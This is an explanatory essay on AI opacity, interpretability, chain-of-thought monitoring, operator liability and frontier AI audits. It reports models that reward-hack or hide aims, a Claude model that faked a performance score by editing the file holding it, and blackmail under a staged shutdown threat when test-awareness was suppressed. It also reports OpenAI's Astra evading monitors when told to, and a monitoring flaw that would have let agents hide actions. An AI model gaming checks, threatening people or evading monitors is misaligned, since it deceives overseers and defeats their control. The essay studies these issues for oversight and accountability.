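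Gurnee and colleagues then tried the lens on models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began to answer, and almost none of these appeared in a normal model. Another had learned to get higher scores from the systems that graded it during training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" ranked among the lens's top 25 words even when the prompts had nothing to do with those habits, but never did in a model without the hidden aim. An older version of the technique, which assumes that every layer stores information in the same format, showed neither word.

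These tests were easier than a real investigation because the researchers already knew what was wrong with the models and could decide which words to count. Anthropic also describes a case from its pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". Anyone who read the log could have seen the edit, so the lens was useful mainly as evidence that the edit wasn't an innocent mistake.

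Inspection may also reveal when good behaviour in a test is misleading. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and it never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. It may therefore have behaved well partly because it had registered that the scenario was staged.

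Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more cautious about this last result. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic commissioned, he points out that suppressing a word also changes what the model is likely to write, and that this alone could affect whether it makes a threat. He finds the central discovery convincing and wants to use the lens on Google's own models. But he expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and he says that basically no existing technique can reliably flag everything important. He would use the lens to suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which investigators would then check by other means.

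False alarms matter most when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a hidden harmful aim, and a tool catches every such case but also flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations. Reviewers would have to check about 100 false alarms for each real case. An irresponsible company probably wouldn't pay for that work, even if a responsible one might.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model. It can only identify concepts that have a single token of their own, and it doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. The researchers can't make sense of some of its readings. The patterns it detects account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and much routine processing happens outside them. The lens falls well short of Anthropic's goal for 2027, though it lets researchers do far more than anyone could a few years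 ago.

Using the lens also requires access to the model's weights, so an operator who rents a closed model can't run it. Even a perfect reading of MJ Rathbun's model might have shown a hostile aim without showing whether the operator had asked for it.

### Reading what a model writes while it works

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it takes no special mathematics, and a developer can have people or another AI system check it for signs of trouble. Monitorability is the extent to which such checks reveal what a model is doing. Chains of thought are the closest thing to a readable version of a large model that developers have been able to use at scale, but they are becoming less reliable.

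OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company's more detailed model card calls this a "substantial decrease". OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check models without relying on the chain of thought.

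The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so it doesn't show that the model does this in ordinary use. OpenAI says that Astra behaves better than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is reassuring if the flags are equally reliable for both models. But if the checks relied partly on the chain of thought, they may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which could account for some of the improvement.

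Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a paper in 2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Nanda doesn't expect it to work forever either, because larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He sees tools like the Jacobian lens as a backup.

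The trend weakens the argument that developers will make models more readable on their own. OpenAI wanted to preserve monitorability and said so publicly, but it still released a less monitorable model. It had reasons to think the release was safe, including the model's better behaviour in tests and the monitoring it added. But a company that cared less about monitorability would have had even less reason to hold back.

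### Publishing the weights

Outsiders don't need a developer's permission to examine a model whose weights are public. Nanda's team reproduced the main findings about the Jacobian lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic has released code for the method and helped set up a public demonstration on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* takes readers through a small example on one. Nobody outside Anthropic can examine Claude this way unless the company gives them access.

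Repeating the work on another model also showed where the results may differ. In Claude, replacing an intermediate step such as "France" in the middle layers changed the final answer more effectively than replacing the answer itself, which suggests that the model works in steps. Nanda found that in Qwen the two replacements worked about equally well on some of the prompts he examined. Researchers at a single company who studied only its own models might not have noticed this difference.

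Open weights also make people less dependent on a few companies. The developer of a closed model decides who may study it, and can change or withdraw the model during a study. A downloaded copy stays the same until its owner changes it. This helps with update opacity, because a hospital can keep using the version it tested and an auditor can return to that version a year later. It doesn't help a victim whose opponent controls the only copy of a modified model, because the opponent can change it again or delete it.

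Critics of open weights can fairly reply that access to a model doesn't guarantee understanding of it. Even specialists such as Nanda's team can interpret only part of what goes on in a model, and most people who download one never look at its internals. The weights also don't show what data the developer used or which tests the model failed. Being able to download the underlying model is little help to someone harmed by an agent if she doesn't know which model the agent used or who was running it.

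A more serious objection is that publication lets anyone become an operator, including people a developer would have turned away. The developer can't see what they do with the model, correct a fault in their copies or end their access. Someone with enough skill can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. Careful researchers gain this freedom, but so do malicious operators, who have the most reason to want it.

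OpenAI's precautions for Astra show how much can depend on keeping control of a model. OpenAI says that Astra, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It monitors outside customers whenever they use the model with tools, and it has trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If OpenAI published the weights, it could no longer monitor people who ran the model on their own computers or know which of them to flag.

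Supporters of open weights may answer that developers don't supervise closed models very well either. As far as anyone knows, none of the companies whose models MJ Rathbun used stepped in after the attack. Still, any of them could have closed the operator's account if Shambaugh had been able to tell them whose it was. That option would not have existed if the operator had run the model on their own computer.

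The strength of each argument depends on the model. Publishing a model that can do little harm gives researchers something to study at little risk, and withholding it would achieve little if similar models are already available. With a model as capable as Astra, a single malicious operator might do enough damage to outweigh the benefits of a good deal of research. But researchers may need to study the most capable models to learn how those work. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly on large commercial models and do not know whether small ones have the same internal structure to the same degree. Nanda's results on Qwen suggest that at least the main features of that structure are also present in a model with 27 billion parameters.

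A developer can also let selected outsiders examine the weights without publishing them. This would allow much of the same research while keeping the model away from malicious operators, but the developer would again choose who examines the weights.

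## The view that operators must answer for harm whatever the model

Some lawyers and philosophers think the main duty should fall on the people who run AI systems, without waiting for models that people can understand. An operator decides whether to use a system, what to do with its output, and how to handle complaints. A court or regulator can judge these decisions without looking inside the model. On this view, an operator who harms people should answer for it whether the system was a neural network or a spreadsheet.

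### The decisions that operators make

Suppose a welfare agency buys a model that gives every claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. The agency has to choose the score at which payments stop. A threshold of 60 catches more fraud than a threshold of 80, but it also stops payments to more honest people. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the scores don't measure. The agency also decides whether staff review a case before the payment stops, how easily a claimant can appeal, and whether a rise in successful appeals is a reason to suspend the system. It can make all of these decisions badly even if the model is just four readable rules.

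A 2023 version of this argument concerned much larger dangers. AI company leaders and researchers had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that the statement seemed to be about an autonomous rogue agent and left out people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. They argued that whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do it first. They also warned that the rules some industry leaders wanted would entrench those leaders' power.

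This argument is about which dangers come sooner. It suggests that rules for negligent and reckless people would be useful now, even if nobody can say how dangerous future models will be. It doesn't show that an AI system can do little harm unless someone orders it to, and Lazar and colleagues did not propose a liability law.

Wood and Rebera begin by arguing that, other things being equal, operators should not deploy an opaque system. They should use a predictable program or have people do the work, unless the opaque system clearly improves outcomes, streamlines the process or saves resources. Operators therefore need a reason to deploy one, but the exceptions are broad, since almost every company that installs an AI system expects to save time or money.

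Most of their discussion concerns soldiers, for whom they set stricter conditions. They say a commander who doesn't understand what mistakes a system might make should not use it. One who knows a little should first look for a predictable system or pass work to subordinates, and should use the opaque system only if she would otherwise be too overloaded to judge well. If she lacks the honesty or self-knowledge to decide this, a superior should stop her from using it. A hospital or bank could adopt a similar rule because it has managers who can refuse to allow a system, but a hobbyist with a downloaded model has no one in that position.

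### Operators as agents of the public

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) explain why operators often make such decisions badly and propose a way to catch them. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose work it can't fully observe. A homeowner, for example, can't see whether a builder has saved money on the insulation behind the walls. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal. The agents are both the developers and the operators of systems used to make important decisions about people.

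It is easy to see a government agency as the public's agent, because it uses powers that the public has delegated to it, but this is less obvious for a private bank. Cofone and Strandburg answer that the law already gives private firms duties to the public, such as the duty not to discriminate, when they lend, hire, let homes or admit students. One could object that obeying a law doesn't make a bank the public's agent, but their proposals don't depend much on that label. They require only that the bank has duties to the public and that the public can't see whether it meets them.

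The agent's interests can first diverge from the public's when somebody designs or buys the system. Every such system relies on a proxy for something the operator can't measure directly, such as a maths test used to predict job performance. A better proxy costs the operator money, while much of the harm from a proxy's mistakes falls on other people. The operator may therefore spend too little on improving the proxy, or spend only to avoid the mistakes it would be blamed for. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of PredPol, a program that predicts crimes for the police. More than 99 per cent of its predictions were false alarms. A police department will complain if the program misses a crime, but the people it wrongly flags have no say in whether the department keeps using it.

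Automation doesn't remove this self-interest. Amazon once built a system to screen job applicants, partly to make hiring more neutral, and trained it on the company's past hiring data. The system put women at a disadvantage, and the bias now came from the people who chose the training data instead of the hiring managers.

Operators also have reason to resist requests for information, because disclosure can bring lawsuits, embarrassment and new competitors, while most of its benefits go to others. Cofone and Strandburg therefore expect operators to exaggerate the dangers of disclosure. An operator can also use technical opacity as cover, pointing out that nobody understands the model's internals while withholding information that people would understand, such as where the training data came from or what the developer trained the model to predict. It may even choose an unreadable model when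 a readable one would do nearly as well.

Their remedy starts with the system's error profile, which records how its mistakes fall across types of error and groups of people. They want the law to make developers calculate this profile and make operators publish it, together with the outcomes for each group. Four patterns would count as warning signs:

- The system makes many errors of every type.
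- It makes far more errors of one type than of another, and no social reason justifies the difference.
- It makes more errors about one group than about another.
- Its errors tend to help one group and hurt another, even if the total is similar for both.

COMPAS, the American risk score, showed the last pattern. Its overall error rates were similar for black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

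A strong warning sign would create a rebuttable presumption that the operator or developer has put its own interests before the public's. A court or regulator would accept this until that party disproved it. The operator or developer would then have to justify the pattern or disclose more about the system, and disclose more again if the new information also looked bad. An operator with no error profile has already failed the minimum standard, and Cofone and Strandburg suggest that regulators might ban the system. When nobody knows the right answers, a marked difference in outcomes between groups can trigger the presumption instead.

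None of this requires anyone to understand the model. But Cofone and Strandburg give no figure for how many errors are too many. They think the answer varies with the context and needs both expert and political judgement, so a timid regulator could make the test very weak.

### The test applied to 10,000 benefit claimants

In an invented example, a welfare agency uses an AI system to look for fraud among 10,000 claimants, 500 of whom are fraudulent. The system misses 10 of the 500, or 2 per cent. It also wrongly flags 1,900 of the 9,500 honest claimants.

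| Honest claimants | Number | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Group B | 7,500 | 900 | 12% |
| Both groups | 9,500 | 1,900 | 20% |

The agency could truthfully announce that its system catches 98 per cent of fraud, but about four in five of the 2,390 people it flags are honest. The system misclassifies 19 per cent of all claimants, while one that never flagged anyone would misclassify only 5 per cent. That second system would catch no fraud, which is one reason to look at the types of error separately.

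The system flags 190 honest people for every fraud it misses. Cofone and Strandburg say that denying food aid to a family that needs it is almost certainly worse than giving it to a family that doesn't. If the same is true here, the system makes the worse error far more often. An honest member of group A is also about four times as likely to be flagged as an honest member of group B. Group A makes up 21 per cent of honest claimants and receives 53 per cent of the wrongful flags. Under Cofone and Strandburg's test, the agency would have to explain both patterns.

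The agency might be able to justify using a rough system if a flag leads only to a quick check by staff and payments continue in the meantime. Cofone and Strandburg allow for this when a more careful review follows. The agency has a much weaker case if a flag stops payments at once.

For the second pattern, the agency might say that it had less data on group A and that collecting more would be expensive. Cofone and Strandburg accept that this can happen, but they don't want the agency to decide alone whether equal treatment is worth the cost, because the agency would pay for the improvement while the errors harm group A. The agency would have to disclose enough for others to judge, including where its data came from, how well the data represent group A, what the system is meant to predict, and how the developer tested it.

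The threshold may matter more than the model. Suppose a higher threshold would cut wrongful flags from 1,900 to 600 but raise missed frauds from 10 to 50. If each missed fraud costs the agency €5,000, the change would cost 40 × €5,000 = €200,000 and spare 1,300 honest people a wrongful flag. It is worth making if a wrongful flag does more than about €154 of harm, which a few weeks without benefits would easily exceed. But the harm to claimants would not appear in the agency's accounts, so an agency that looked only at its own budget would keep the lower threshold unless checking the extra flags cost more than €200,000.

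In this example, the agency would also find it easier to count the wrongful flags, which hurt honest claimants, than the missed frauds, which do not. It can find the wrongful flags by investigating everyone the system flagged. The missed frauds are hidden among 7,610 people the system did not flag, and a random check of 2,000 of them would turn up only two or three. Cofone and Strandburg accept estimates, provided that the agency explains how it made them.

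### Gaming and trade secrets

An agency might refuse to disclose more, arguing that fraudsters would learn how to avoid detection. Cofone and Strandburg use "gaming" for behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. Disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions hold. The proxy used to judge eligibility must be loose enough to manipulate. The disclosed information must concern something people can change. The change must be worth the effort and expense. It must also improve a person's result without making them more eligible.

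They illustrate this with a charity that wants employees who are devoted to community service. If it requires five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, it can safely publish the rule, because hardly anyone would do that much unpaid work just to get the job. If it requires only ten hours in total, anyone can qualify in a weekend or two, but that rule was a poor guide to devotion even before the charity published it. In general, accurate proxies are hard to game, and there is little reason to keep very inaccurate ones secret.

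There are exceptions, such as when the police identify gang members by watching a hideout. The method may be very accurate until the gang learns of it and moves. Moderately accurate systems are a harder problem, because disclosure may help both cheats and honest people who want to correct mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg concede that a secret system that people could game is sometimes the best available option.

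The fraud system in the example might be such a case. It misses very few frauds, which suggests that the agency cares about keeping cheats out and makes its worry more believable. The agency could still publish the error profile, the sources of its data and any factors that people can't change, such as age. It could show the rest to an auditor or regulator under a duty of confidentiality. This deals with fraud detection better than Rudin's answer, which relied on people improving themselves.

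Companies also defend trade secrets by arguing that nobody would invest in building a good system if competitors could copy it. Cofone and Strandburg reply that this doesn't apply when a government builds a system for itself, because taxpayers have already paid for it. The argument is weak when a government orders a custom-made system, since the developer can include its costs in the price. It is strongest for an accurate system that a company has developed for sale. A bad system contains little worth copying, and disclosing its faults could help someone build a better one.

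Secrecy can also last longer than it should. A competitor can usually buy a secretly designed machine and take it apart, which limits how long secrecy protects the inventor. Nobody can do this with a lender's scoring system, because each applicant sees only her own result. Secrecy may protect the wrong kind of investment too, because buyers who can't tell a good system from a bad one won't reward the developer of the good one.

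European courts already have a way to deal with such claims. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of how the check used her data. If the credit company claims a trade secret, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much she may see.

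### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government programme that demanded money from welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe. Benefits depend on a person's fortnightly earnings, but the tax office has a figure for their annual earnings. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* describes how the system compared the two and, if they didn't seem to match, sent a debt notice without human oversight.

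To make the comparison, the system spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits, but the system assumes she earned A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000. The method was bound to fail for people with irregular work, many of whom need benefits because their work is irregular.

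The department made no inquiries of its own before demanding an explanation, according to official inquiry findings quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). Recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, and the inquiry had no doubt that some paid because they couldn't prove it. The programme issued more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful notices and collected over A$750 million of that from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. The inquiry also linked at least three suicides to the programme, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

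Technical opacity played no part in this, since anyone who knew the method could have checked it with a calculator. The harm could also have begun without secrecy, and critics soon understood what was wrong. According to the report summary in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the programme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that members of an appeals tribunal had repeatedly rejected the averaging method.

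Secrecy probably helped the programme to last. Tribunal rulings at that level are not public, so one person's victory did little to help the next person. The inquiry found that officials had continued the programme despite knowing it was unlawful, and victims reopened their court case because of evidence the inquiry uncovered. If victims had seen the government's legal advice in 2016, they might have stopped the programme much sooner.

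In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, which brought the total redress to about A$2.4 billion, most of it cancelled or refunded debts. The money came from taxpayers, and a penalty on a department may do little to deter officials who don't expect to pay any of it themselves. In The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, the head of the Australian Council of Social Service complains that the people who designed and approved the programme have not had to answer for it. Australia's anti-corruption commission reinvestigated six people and published a 445-page report in March 2026, but it heard all 39 witnesses in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece, harshly criticises that decision.

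### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as fraudsters between about 2005 and 2019, and later counts are higher. If it found a mistake with a parent's childcare allowance, such as a missing signature or an unpaid share of the fees, it often demanded the whole year's allowance back. Many families suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. It promised each recognised victim at least €30,000.

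Unlike Robodebt, this case involved a model that learned from data. From 2013 the authority used it to score applications for risk and sent those with the highest scores to staff for review. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation found that non-Dutch nationality raised the score and that staff weren't told why an application had scored highly. A reviewer who saw only a high score might well have assumed that something was wrong with the application. So opacity probably affected which families came under suspicion, although Amnesty's account doesn't establish whether the model was inherently unreadable or the authority simply didn't pass on the reasons.

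The amount parents had to repay followed from an all-or-nothing reading of the law, not from the model. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. Investigators also pursued whole groups of parents because they suspected a childminding agency, as they did with about 300 families in 2014. This didn't require a model, and the authority could have ruined these families using only paper records.

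Secrecy mattered more in the Netherlands than in Australia. Parents often couldn't find out what they were accused of, so they could hardly contest it. Some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. The Dutch data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its discriminatory use of nationality data, years after the practice began. A published table of reviews by nationality, of the kind Cofone and Strandburg want, could have revealed the discrimination much earlier.

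### Operators' duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts most of its duties on developers, but it also regulates operators, which it calls "deployers". The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including many that help decide on jobs, loans, school places and public benefits. An operator of such a system must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The operator must also monitor the system, stop using it if it seems dangerous, report serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

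The operator must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make a decision about them, and in many cases they can demand an explanation of the system's role. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. An operator that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

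These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company may keep using an older system without meeting the new rules until the system's design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2030 to make their older systems comply.

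Even then, the Act would not make every operator answer for harm whatever the model. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a new system like Robodebt would probably fall outside it, though European data protection law does restrict important decisions that are fully automated, however simple the program. The Act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which could include many people who run agents at home.

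Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US federal agencies keep a file on each AI system they use, with its purpose, test results and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new public procedure. This would help with update opacity, but it is only a proposal, and US agencies already report more than 3,600 uses of AI.

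### Who has to prove what

What a victim must prove to get compensation depends on the kind of liability. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds. Under fault liability, the victim must show that someone caused the damage intentionally or through carelessness. Under product liability, she must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Under strict liability, she need only show that the harm resulted from a risk for which the other party is responsible.

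Opaque systems make fault and defects hard to prove. Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They assumed that the defendant would hand over documents, training data and logs, and still found that an expert could have great difficulty establishing the cause. They concluded that the law should make the victim's task easier.

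The EU has since done this for product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and AI systems. A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, though the court must protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

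Under another presumption, a developer can no longer win simply because nobody can explain its model. If a victim has received the evidence but the product's complexity still makes a defect, or its link to the damage, excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that the defect or link is likely. The court must then presume it, though the defendant can try to disprove it.

The directive is of limited help against operators because it applies mainly to manufacturers, importers and sellers. An operator counts as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the product, for example by retraining the model in a way that creates new risks. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. Most victims of Robodebt or the Dutch scandal could not have used it to recover the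 money the authorities took. The directive also excludes free open-source software supplied outside a business.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to sue careless operators. Courts could have ordered disclosure and presumed that an operator's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against operators therefore depend largely on each country's own rules about fault.

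Rules about proof also can't help with harm that nobody notices. In the earlier numerical example, outsiders noticed only 30 per cent of the harms from the opaque system. Even if a legal presumption allowed victims to prove all of those, the irresponsible operator still wouldn't pay for care, because he does so only when the chance that a harm is both noticed and proved is above one in three. A published error profile could raise the chance above that level by helping outsiders to notice more harms.

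### Late, penniless and anonymous

Critics object that liability comes too late. Robodebt's victims reached their last settlement ten years after the programme began, and no settlement could restore a marriage or a life. Supporters can answer that liability is supposed to prevent harm by making operators careful. But this requires operators to believe they will have to pay, and neither the Australian department nor the Dutch authority behaved as if it believed that. Duties that apply before any harm occurs are a better answer. On the first day, a regulator could stop an agency from using a system that has no error profile.

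Liability also does little to deter people who couldn't pay damages, such as the hobbyist in the numerical example. Many countries deal with a similar problem among car owners by making them buy insurance. The insurer compensates the victim and can charge reckless drivers more. This could work for companies that use AI, although insurers would find it hard to set a price for a system whose failures nobody can predict. It would work less well for private individuals, because the police can't detect an uninsured agent running in someone's home as easily as they can check a number plate.

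Anonymous operators are even harder to reach, as Shambaugh found with the person behind MJ Rathbun. A court can sometimes order a website or model provider to identify a customer, but this takes time and money, and the provider may know only a false name. A malicious operator will leave as little information as possible.

The law could instead make developers and hosting companies pay for harm caused by an operator they supplied if nobody can find him. This would give them a reason to check their customers' identities and cut off dangerous customers. But it moves the duty away from the operator, and its effect depends heavily on which model he uses, because nobody can cut him off from weights he has already downloaded.

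## The view that independent auditors need access to company records and models

Buyers choosing a model, and courts judging an operator who used it, often have to rely on what the developer says about its own safeguards. A developer may say that it watches for misuse, tests new models for dangerous abilities and guards its weights against theft, but few outsiders can check these claims. Supporters of auditing want independent experts to examine the company's records and models, then tell everyone else whether the claims are true.

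Supporters of this view don't think publication alone would be enough. A full account of how a developer detects hackers would help hackers avoid detection, and publishing the developer's logs would expose customers' private conversations. Most people couldn't make sense of the material anyway. Investors have a similar problem with company accounts. They can't go through a company's invoices and bank statements, so an auditor does it for them and publishes an opinion.

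Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against leaving audits to a company's own staff, who may share the same blind spots and feel pressure to approve a release on time. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself. Among the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39 per cent reported undue pressure from managers. Without audits, a careless AI developer can also make the same promises as a careful one at much lower cost.

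### What an audit would cover

Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. He founded AVERI, an institute that promotes audits and plans to pilot them. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that it doesn't aim to become the auditor itself. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or insure AI risks, and those organisations would probably gain business if the proposal succeeded.

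Frontier AI here means general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the best available. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, an independent examiner verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. These standards may come from the law, industry practice or the company's own policies. Without them, a company could pass by promising almost nothing. Verifying the claims and evaluating the systems both require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

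The audit would cover four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as fraud or cyberattacks.
- Unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files.
- Failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights or customers' data.
- "Emergent social phenomena", which are harms that arise from the way people and AI systems interact, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

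The MJ Rathbun case could count as misuse or as unintended behaviour, depending on what the operator intended. An auditor examining the developer of the agent's model wouldn't have to decide which it was, because the developer should have precautions against both.

### Why auditors should examine the whole company

An accurate test of one model can still mislead people about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer usually runs many versions of its models at once, including research versions and versions for particular customers. An auditor might find the main product well protected and never see an internal tool with much wider permissions.

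Even when the model stays the same, the company may change the model's instructions, filters or tools, so that customers no longer get the system the auditor tested. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. A model might refuse to plan a cyberattack but carry out the steps when an agent program passes them on one at a time. Even good safeguards against misuse by customers do little to prevent harm if a thief can copy the weights and run the model without them.

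Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at governance and computing hardware as well as models. Governance includes who decides on a release, what happens after an incident, and whether staff cut corners. Hardware records can reveal a model that nobody has told the auditor about. If a company can't account for a large share of its computing time, it may be hiding something or may not know what its staff are doing.

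### The four AI Assurance Levels

Financial auditors promise much less than the absence of fraud, though many people believe a clean audit rules it out. To avoid the same misunderstanding, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence a finding deserves. The dates and costs below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible? | Cost |
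|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | For a few weeks or months: black-box access to several versions of one system, with its chain of thought and with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Yes | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | For several months: some of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews with staff | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | By mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
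| AAL-3, high | For several years: white-box access to all models, training data, all relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Early 2027 at best | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanently: everything above, plus hardware inspections, unannounced visits and several independent teams | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | Late 2027 at best | Several million dollars a year |

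They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. At these levels, an auditor can find mistakes and neglect, but a company that set out to deceive the auditor could succeed. AAL-4 is meant for cases where nobody trusts the company at all, such as under a treaty between the United States and China.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September 2026 that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these assessors will see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires.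 Apollo is sending six people for four months. The work resembles AAL-2 in length and access, but each assessor examines a few particular claims instead of the whole company.

AAL-3 would need auditors with a continuing presence inside the company. US regulators already place inspectors inside the largest banks and nuclear plants, and Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access. Anthropic's evaluators would have access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out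 that the companies still decide much of what outsiders may see and publish.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer says that it monitors all use of its model and closes the accounts of people who use it for cyberattacks.

At AAL-1, the auditor could open test accounts, send requests that resemble an attack and see whether the developer reacts. She could also read the monitoring policy and ask who is in charge of it. But she would have to take the company's word that the monitor covers every customer and that staff act on its alerts.

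At AAL-2, an auditor could take a sample of past alerts and trace what staff did about each one. If the policy requires a review within a day and staff usually take three weeks, she would find out. She could also check a sample of sessions to see whether the monitor was running. If the monitor missed a random 1 per cent of sessions, a sample of 100 would fail to reveal the gap 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 300 would fail 5 per cent of the time. But if the gap affected a single product and the company left that product out of the records it provided, a larger sample wouldn't help.

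An AAL-3 auditor could examine any product she chose. She would depend on automatic checks to warn her if someone switched the monitor off, and records of computing time would help reveal a large model running outside it.

At AAL-4, auditors would assume the company might falsify its logs. They would use logs that can't be altered without leaving a trace, inspect the computers, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden activity. Much of this technology isn't ready for systems as large as the leading developers' systems.

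Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how the company monitors agents on its internal systems. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. The visit was as short as an AAL-1 audit, but the researchers could read internal code and talk to some technical staff, access they probably needed to find the flaw in the monitor itself.

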